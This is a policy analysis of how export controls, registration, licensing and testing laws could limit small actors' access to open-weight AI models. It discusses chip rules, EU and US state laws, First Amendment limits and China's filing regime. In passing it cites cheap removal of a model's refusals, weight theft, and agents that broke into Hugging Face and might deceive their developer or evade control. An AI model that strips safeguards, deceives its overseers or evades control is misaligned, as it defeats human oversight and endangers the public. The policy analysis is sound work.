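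There is some evidence that handgun permit laws reduce gun homicides. McCourt and colleagues (2020), in the *American Journal of Public Health*, compared Connecticut, which began requiring a permit to buy any handgun in 1995, with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. They estimated that the permits cut gun homicides by about 28%. They also estimated that gun homicides rose by about 47% when Missouri repealed a similar law in 2007. Two states are a small sample, and the estimates depend on how well the comparison states show what would have happened without the legal changes. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that such laws affect only people who were never going to shoot anyone.

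This is probably because most illegal guns begin as legal ones. In a 2016 government survey of American prisoners who had carried a gun during their crime, about 43% had got it on the street or from the underground market, and only about 10% from a shop or other retail source. A permit law can reduce the number of guns that reach the street, though it can't prevent sales there.

Printed guns weaken this method. In 2013 Cody Wilson, an American gun-rights activist, published the files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department made him take them down within days, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Later designs work much better, and one from 2020 uses no parts that European law controls. American police recovered about 1,600 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, though many were built from kits of nearly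 finished parts, not printed. Someone who prints a gun in a country with strict laws still has to find ammunition.

An open-weight model is like the file for a printed gun, and the chips that run it are like the printer. The permit laws probably work because a gun sold to one person is unavailable to anyone else, so a smaller supply raises the price for everyone. Downloading a model doesn't reduce the supply for others. The Connecticut result is therefore better evidence of what governments could achieve by controlling who rents chips than of what they could achieve by banning downloads.

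It is harder to say who benefits from guns. A gun can protect its owner, but mostly by threatening or injuring someone else, so it tends to help whoever acts first. The same is partly true of models that can attack software.

### Cryptography

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, so they sold software abroad with 40-bit keys and kept 128-bit keys for customers at home. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of about 250 computers.

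US export controls on encryption failed because one programmer could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer without anyone seeing. Phil Zimmermann released a program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed the code as books, which the law allowed them to export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government abandoned most of the controls in January 2000.

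Export controls on encryption are the best case for the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Criminals and foreign spies could easily get PGP, while ordinary customers abroad used the weak encryption that came with their web browsers. That weak encryption was still causing trouble in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using the short keys of the 1990s.

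But encryption also favours defence to an unusual degree. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, and adds almost no work for the user. AI has no known equivalent, since a better model helps attackers as well as defenders. Encryption helped some criminals hide, but its wide use protected far more people from them. The failure of export controls would have been a disaster if the technology had mainly helped people break codes.

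The history of cryptography is a good guide to what happens after someone publishes a model's weights, because people can easily copy files across borders and governments can't get them back. The comparison works poorly for pretraining, because one person could write PGP but no one person can pretrain a successor to Kimi K3. Strong encryption also came from dozens of countries, whereas most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few companies in China. Governments can therefore still affect the supply of new models, even if they can do little about existing ones.

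### Code as speech

The encryption controls also faced a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held that source code is speech. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

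The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case therefore did not settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it had. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

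The reasoning in *Bernstein* applies poorly to model weights. The panel stressed that programmers read source code, and it said that its ruling didn't cover all software. Weights are a long list of numbers, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain in *Open-Access AI* that outsiders can't use them to predict how a change will affect the model or to recover the training data. A developer could reply that researchers do study weights and publish what they find. Even if a court accepted that, it could follow *Corley* and allow restrictions aimed at what a model does. The encryption cases therefore protect open-weight developers less than they first appear to, though they would make a broad ban risky to defend.

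### Which comparison fits which stage

The four comparisons fit different parts of the process, and which one fits depends as much on scale as on the type of work. The chip numbers in the table follow from DeepSeek's published figures for V3 and from the memory that Kimi K3 needs.

| Activity | Chips needed | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | About 34,000 | Fissile material |
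| Repeating DeepSeek-V3's final run over a year | About 320 | Chemical precursors |
| Removing a released model's refusals | Few, for under $500 | Printed guns |
| Running Kimi K3 | About 10 to 20 | Published encryption software |

A small actor can afford everything in the table except the item in the first row. The nuclear comparison therefore applies to the models that only large developers can train. It matters for small actors mainly because some of those developers publish their models' weights. If controls slow down a developer that publishes its weights, small actors also wait longer for its next model.

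### Chips as the equivalent of fissile material

A strategy proposed in 2025 would have governments track advanced AI chips as they do fissile material and chemical precursors, to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile states. It also includes protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models, because controlling chips alone wouldn't be enough.

Controlling chips is promising because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese manufacturer produces most of the advanced ones, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. A government could restrict large training runs much more easily by controlling chips than by policing what programmers write.

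But AI chips differ greatly from fissile material. Inspectors count plutonium in kilograms, whereas manufacturers sell millions of chips a year to companies with good reasons for buying them. Better methods also let the same chip train a more capable model each year, while a kilogram of plutonium remains equally useful to a bomb-maker. To keep a limit on chips effective, a government would therefore have to lower it repeatedly, until it covered computing that ordinary businesses use.

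### The rule of 19 November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but for several years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve this demand, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

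The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that give certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. It covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for a chip is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit in H100s is:

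12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the rule tries to prevent evasion. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't evade the rule by splitting a training run between sites. The rule also covers renting through an intermediary. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers, and a centre that has already bought its chips needs permission to start serving a covered company. Advanced chips going to Brazil and the four Asian countries named above also require licences, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. These requirements to know the customer resemble controls on chemical precursors more than the guarding of plutonium.

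At the rate DeepSeek achieved, a cluster at the 750-chip limit could repeat V3's final run in about five months but would take more than twelve years to do 10^26 FLOP. Renting that many chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million, so even a small Chinese actor that spent $10 million evenly over a year would stay under the limit. Altering or running a released model takes far fewer chips. The rule therefore restricts the companies that produce the strongest Chinese open-weight models but almost no one who downloads them.

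It also does not restrict the weights themselves. The Bureau used the same rule to repeal an earlier, unenforced control on exporting some model weights. This is consistent with the view in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that developers lose control once weights are public and that export controls have to apply at other points.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority. It now maintains that its 2023 rules prohibited such services all along, which surprised companies that had been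 selling them openly.

### Delays at Chinese developers

Chinese companies say the rule will hurt them. Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Tencent's president told investors it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

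Moonshot seems especially exposed because it prefers to rent chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the company who said that losing all overseas access could extend the usual six months between its major releases to twelve or more. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. If each release were still as close to the frontier as before, doubling the interval would add three months to the average age of Moonshot's newest model. Small actors would be less affected if another developer released a strong model in between.

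The evidence about Z.ai is less clear. The company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, but a rule that took effect on 19 November can't explain much of that delay. A source told reporters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for it, and that the rule could push the release into 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects action against distillation to slow updates to existing models fairly soon, and limits on computing to slow the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. All the estimates about Z.ai and Moonshot come from anonymous sources, and most are forecasts.

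Developers are already adapting. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times the size. Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe and has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models for distillation. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, which Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working on with Huawei for some time. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

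If China did lose a third of its computing power, its developers could reach their planned level about four or five months late, with methods improving 3x a year. They would still fall further behind American developers, who benefit from the same kinds of improvement without losing the chips. This roughly matches the methamphetamine case, in which a sharp disruption was followed by adaptation, though building new chip factories takes far longer than finding a new chemical supplier.

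The controls also depend on the government that runs them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. In November the department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Existing data centres that serve covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and the Bureau will judge each application separately. If it approves most of them, the delays may be short.

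### Copying and theft

Chip controls have to succeed much more often than nuclear controls. When nuclear controls fail, one more country may get the bomb, but every other country still has to build its own. If one developer gets enough chips, trains a dangerous model and publishes the weights, anyone in the world can download them. Controls that stop nine developers out of ten might delay this, but they would not limit who can get the tenth developer's model.

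Theft creates a similar problem for closed models. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, but Pakistan still needed years and large plants to enrich uranium. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. The owner would still have the original, so it might not notice the theft. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them on 4chan.

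Andreessen's reply to Khosla was therefore good, but it supports better security rather than giving the weights away. Most small actors couldn't break into a leading laboratory, but they could use stolen weights if a more capable thief published them. They would still need chips to run the model, and chip controls could limit how many copies they ran at once. But running a single copy of even Kimi K3 takes far fewer chips than the roughly 750 at which the November rule begins to apply.

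## Registration, licensing and testing laws, and whom they reach

Besides restricting chips, governments can put legal duties on the people who develop and release models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do this. Most of the duties fall on companies that spend far more than $10 million on a model, so premise 4 of the argument from access, that nothing makes small actors align their models, is close to true as far as these laws go.

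### What each kind of law could do about a small actor

Registration is a duty to notify an authority of a model or a developer. It gives officials a name and an address, but criminals are unlikely to register. The duty can still make them easier to prosecute where failing to register is an offence, because a prosecutor can prove the failure without showing that the model hurt anyone.

Licensing goes further than registration because the authority can refuse permission. Someone who ignores a registration law can ignore a licensing law too, unless they need something from a company that obeys it. For example, if cloud providers were allowed to rent chips only to licence holders, an unlicensed group would have to find chips elsewhere.

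Mandatory testing laws require the developer or an outside body to measure what a model can do, usually before release. This can affect small actors indirectly, when a large developer tests a model and decides not to publish the weights. In an audit, an outsider examines the company rather than the model, checking whether it did what the law or its own safety plan required. Audits do little to control an individual who has already downloaded a model's weights.

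None of the laws described here requires a licence, though the wording of the Illinois law comes closest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the Act states no grounds on which officials can reject a developer, so this is registration. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. A year of penalties would be less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company required to file.

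### The rules in Europe and three American states

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Dates | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models above about 10^23 FLOP that generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | A free and open licence removes the documentation duty |
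| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or ones the European Commission designates | The duties above, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | As above | No exemption |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Transparency reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | Since January 2026 | Same duties as closed models |
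| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration for large developers | January 2027 | Same duties as closed models |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly audit of large developers | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Same duties as closed models |

The European exemption for open models applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A model that is free only for research, or only for companies with fewer than a certain number of users, doesn't qualify. Developers that qualify must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

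Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, people who alter someone else's model also become responsible as developers if the alteration uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its limit is about 1.9 × 10^24, which would cost more than $3 million at DeepSeek's prices. The evaluators who removed Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than $500 used several thousand times less compute than that. Anyone who does cross the limit has to document only the modification.

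The limit can be much lower if the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. For an ordinary model, the limit is then a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about $55,000 of computing. A start-up that fine-tunes heavily could exceed that, though it can usually estimate the original's compute from the number of active weights and training tokens.

The American state laws are very similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that those two states and Illinois have created a national standard in practice. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of a single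 incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

These laws regulate developers' honesty and procedures more than the danger of their models. A large developer must follow a framework that it writes itself, and the Illinois Act sets no level of risk above which a company must keep its weights private. The yearly audit mainly checks compliance with the Act, so a company could follow every procedure and still publish a dangerous model.

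The Illinois Act treats publishing weights as a normal way to release a model. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, so a developer must provide the same transparency report whether it sells access or gives the weights away. The framework must describe how the developer protects weights it has not released.

Developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This is harder for a developer whose model strangers have altered, because it may learn of an incident from the news. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she announced an agreement with legislators that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of what it knows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New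 York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the agreement. The concession is sensible, but officials may receive reports with very little in them as a result.

The definition of an incident is narrow as well. In Illinois, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Vapor Panda's espionage campaign would probably not count unless it did $1 billion of damage.

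### What the thresholds cost to reach

At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP, 10^23 FLOP costs about $160,000, 10^25 costs about $16 million and 10^26 costs about $160 million. A small actor that spent all of its $10 million on chip time could reach about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have to meet Europe's basic duties but would have no obligations under the three state laws.

Some much larger developers also stay below the thresholds. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of Europe's upper threshold. Llama 3.1 405B performed no better but took nearly 4 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The two models have similar ability but fall on different sides of it because one developer used its chips more efficiently. The Commission can correct this by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model and justify the designation.

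The problem gets worse as training methods improve. The Illinois agency must recommend updates to the Act in its first report, which is due by January 2029, two years after the Act takes effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it will have fallen ninefold by then. A developer could then use 10^26 FLOP to match a model that needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP in January 2027, without exceeding the Act's compute threshold.

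As a threshold, compute still has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. A threshold based on tested ability would be fairer, but a small developer might have to pay for expensive tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

### SB 1047, the bill California rejected

California nearly adopted a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing to train. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new model if fine-tuning it took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A version fine-tuned with less would have remained partly the original developer's responsibility.

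That last provision made SB 1047 especially important for open-weight models. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither their models nor cheaply altered copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Supporters could say that this put the duty on the only party able to act before release. Critics replied that no developer can foresee everything a stranger might do with $500 of fine-tuning, and that cautious companies would stop publishing weights. Both sides were probably right. If safety training can be removed for a few hundred dollars, a developer that takes reasonable care may have to keep its most dangerous models closed.

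SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who rented enough to train a covered model. The requirement would have been a check on large training runs, but a group altering a released model would have rented far too little to trigger it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That was a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's publication requirement but not its duty to prevent harm.

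New York's law changed in a similar way. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which could have included some small actors. The final text follows California's definition, which has no separate rule for distillation.

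### The federal government's voluntary tests

Congress has not passed a comparable law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary programme instead. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

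The order uses tested ability instead of compute, so it could in principle cover an efficient model that falls below every state's compute threshold. In practice, it may not cover any model that small actors can download. On 4 August, officials told AI companies that open-weight models would not go through the tests, according to unnamed sources in *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests* (The Business Times). *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that the exemption includes Chinese models. A White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework might stay private, which would prevent outsiders from checking exactly what it exempts.

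The exemption makes little sense if the purpose is to find dangerous models in time. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because, unlike closed models, they can't be withdrawn if a problem is discovered later. The administration does have some practical reasons for the exemption. Moonshot is very unlikely to volunteer a model to the National Security Agency, and an American developer that did so might face delays its Chinese competitors avoided. The government can also test open-weight models without the programme, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. But if it tests them only after release, all it can do is warn defenders.

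The main bill in Congress would replace these voluntary arrangements for the largest developers. It began as part of a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. The draft's strictest rules applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those rules would have required them to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

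In July the safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set duties according to the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Trahan's office says it would bring the California, New York and Illinois rules under federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. A stricter version may therefore have a better chance next year, but neither version would do much about someone who alters a downloaded model.

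### Five developers under the same laws

Suppose five actors all do business, or at least have victims, in Europe and the three states. A hobbyist removes the refusals from Kimi K2.5 for $500 and uploads the result. A start-up spends $5 million training a model from scratch. A company with billions in revenue publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A leading laboratory trains a model with the same amount of compute but keeps the weights private. A criminal group downloads a model, alters it and runs it on rented chips.

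| Who | European Union | California, New York, Illinois | Federal tests | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | No developer duties | Nothing | Nothing | The website that hosts the altered copy |
| Start-up | Basic duties, fewer if the model is open | Nothing | Could volunteer a closed model with advanced cyber abilities | Its cloud provider and customers |
| Large open-weight developer | All duties, including testing | All duties | Reportedly left out | Hosts, after release |
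| Leading closed laboratory | All duties, including testing | All duties | Could volunteer | The laboratory itself can withdraw the model |
| Criminal group | No developer duties | Nothing | Nothing | Police, hosts, cloud providers, and the original developer before release |

The start-up's training run uses about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to what DeepSeek used for V3. If the start-up publishes the model under a free licence, EU law requires it to have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data. Neither requirement concerns the model's safety. The legal pressure to align the model comes from ordinary consumer and criminal law, which applies to any product.

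The hobbyist's position would be less clear if the original model had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Illinois Act counts the original training and later fine-tuning together, so the altered copy could qualify as a frontier model. But the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model "using computing power" above the threshold, so a hobbyist who spends $500 on fine-tuning probably doesn't qualify. If a court disagreed, the hobbyist would owe a transparency report. The Act's main fines would still not apply, because they cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

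That limit on fines also helps some well-funded companies. A new laboratory could raise a billion dollars, spend $160 million on a training run and have no revenue. It would owe transparency and incident reports in Illinois but face no fine under those provisions for failing to produce them.

The large open-weight developer and the closed laboratory have nearly the same legal duties, even though the open-weight developer can't withdraw its model after release. If the open-weight developer used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek and needed only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have no more duties than the start-up. A foreign developer might have legal duties that a state attorney general couldn't easily enforce.

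The criminal group has the fewest duties under AI law, but it faces by far the greatest legal risk from other laws. Trump's order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. No law in the first table requires the group's cloud provider to check what the group does with ten or twenty chips. A provider that notices the group breaking its terms might close the account.

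The state laws give victims little help. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts, and that California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. A victim whose bank account the criminals emptied would have to sue on other grounds.

### Whether licensing could work after release

Since existing laws barely affect small actors, some people want governments to license model weights. A developer would need permission before publishing a model, and perhaps a host would need permission to offer it. Opponents correctly object that a licence is useless for models already published, because nobody can recall the copies. For new models, developers would need permission while the files were still private, and a refusal would keep the model from both hobbyists and criminal groups. The law would apply to few companies, since few can train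 strong models, and most of those have offices, staff and a business to lose.

That reply works only in countries whose governments cooperate. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and an American licence wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing one and might increase American firms' dependence on Chinese models. Five Democratic senators who asked Trump for a testing law in August also warned him against restricting American models case by case while Chinese ones appeared "cheaper, easier to access, and more predictable to deploy". To do much about small actors, a licensing law would therefore need a matching Chinese rule or have to rely on companies inside the United States that distribute and run foreign models.

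A licensing law would also need to require tests of altered copies, because testing only the original model reveals little about them. A better example is OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous before releasing it. Such a test would be expensive for a small company, which is a good reason to require it only for models capable enough to justify the expense.

### Duties for hosts

Hugging Face and the cloud companies are much easier to regulate than their users. A government could require model-sharing websites to remove copies made for crime, and require cloud companies to identify customers who run large models. The best released models need expensive chips, so many people who want to misuse one will use a cloud company's.

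A rule can be useful even if some people evade it. Removing the most popular uncensored models would inconvenience casual users, who make up most of the audience, even though somebody could still share weights through a private link or a foreign website, and a criminal with stolen payment details could still rent chips under a false name. Evasion is the usual objection, but a stronger one is that a host often can't tell who is dangerous. Companies testing their own defences want the same hacking abilities as thieves, and a cloud company that inspected its customers' work closely enough to tell the two apart would lose customers who rent private chips to keep their data confidential.

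In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that duties should depend on what an organisation knows and controls. His example is a 2025 California law that requires makers of operating systems to collect users' ages. The law suited Apple and Microsoft, but volunteers who maintain versions of the free system Linux may have no user accounts. Legislators later exempted anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets people copy, change and share it.

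His principle is a good guide for assigning duties. A website can check how a model's uploader describes it, and a cloud company can check who is paying. Only the original developer can leave dangerous material out of pretraining. But the principle doesn't justify giving powerful models an exemption like the one for Linux. The developer of an open-weight model knowingly gives up control by publishing it. If losing control excused the developer from every duty, the riskiest way to release a model would also be the least regulated.

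### The First Amendment

An American licensing law would also face a constitutional challenge. The encryption cases of the 1990s left open whether model weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) acknowledges the uncertainty but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible advice, since courts could strike down a law without them years later, after companies and officials had come to depend on it.

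American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish, which they call prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court itself and prove its case. Later decisions required licensing officials to follow narrow and definite standards. If courts treated model weights like films, an agency could not delay a model's release indefinitely while assessing the risks.

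Supporters of licensing can reply that officials would be judging what a model can do, not what its developer wants to express. Courts allow more regulation of software's function than of its expression, as they did with the program for unlocking DVDs. This argument is stronger for a narrow rule, such as one against publishing a model that gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, than for a rule that lets officials refuse any model they consider unsafe. The federal testing programme would also be a poor basis for a licence, because a developer would struggle to challenge a refusal in court if the test its model had failed was classified.

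Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights to assert against a ban on Chinese weights, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. The Supreme Court relied on that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda. The government would probably cite the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Court upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the country. But the Court's main reason was that TikTok collected data on its American users. A model that someone runs on their own computer need not send any data to China, so the government would have to rely on some other danger.

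Registration is much safer legally because it doesn't prevent anyone from publishing. It does force companies to speak, which courts sometimes object to as well, but they are most tolerant of requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. The safety frameworks may be more vulnerable than the registers, because a developer's opinion of whether its model could help kill more than 50 people is closer to that kind of statement than to a plain fact like its name, address or owners.

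## How such laws have changed access where they were tried

China has required public AI services to file with the government since August 2023, longer than any of the American state laws has been in force. Good evidence exists on how many services have filed, but very little on whether filing has prevented harm. In Europe and the United States, the evidence is mostly reports of companies withdrawing or withholding products and forecasts of compliance costs. A law can affect lawful small developers very differently from people who mean to misuse a model.

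### How a service files in China

China's interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must file if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Companies that use a model only internally don't have to file, nor do laboratories that never offer their models to the Chinese public.

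*What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which helps foreign firms sell software in China, describes two procedures, a full filing and a simpler registration. A firm needs the full filing if it trains its own model, fine-tunes another firm's model or runs a downloaded model on its own servers. If its app only sends requests to a model that has already been filed, it needs the registration, which local officials handle.

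A full filing goes roughly as follows:

1. The provider tests its training data and its model, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends this to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tries out the model.
4. The national regulator reviews the case and may test the model again.
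5. If the service passes, it receives a filing number, which it must display to users.

A technical standard from February 2024 set the pass marks, and a national standard with a similar approach replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, people had to check at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable. The provider also had to put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer. The 5% limit discourages providers from passing by making a model refuse everything.

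The questions covered 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrets and violations of privacy. The tests examined only the unaltered model, and none measured how well a model could break into a computer network.

The interim measures set no deadline for the regulator's decision. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. A large company can wait that long more easily than a start-up with a year of funding.

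### How many have passed, and who they are

The number of filed services has grown quickly. Cui (2025) gives the regulator's early counts, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025. The latest counts come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

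| Date | Services with a full filing | Apps registered to use a filed model |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | Not given |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These counts include only successes. Without the number of services that applied, failed or gave up, nobody outside the government can calculate a pass rate.

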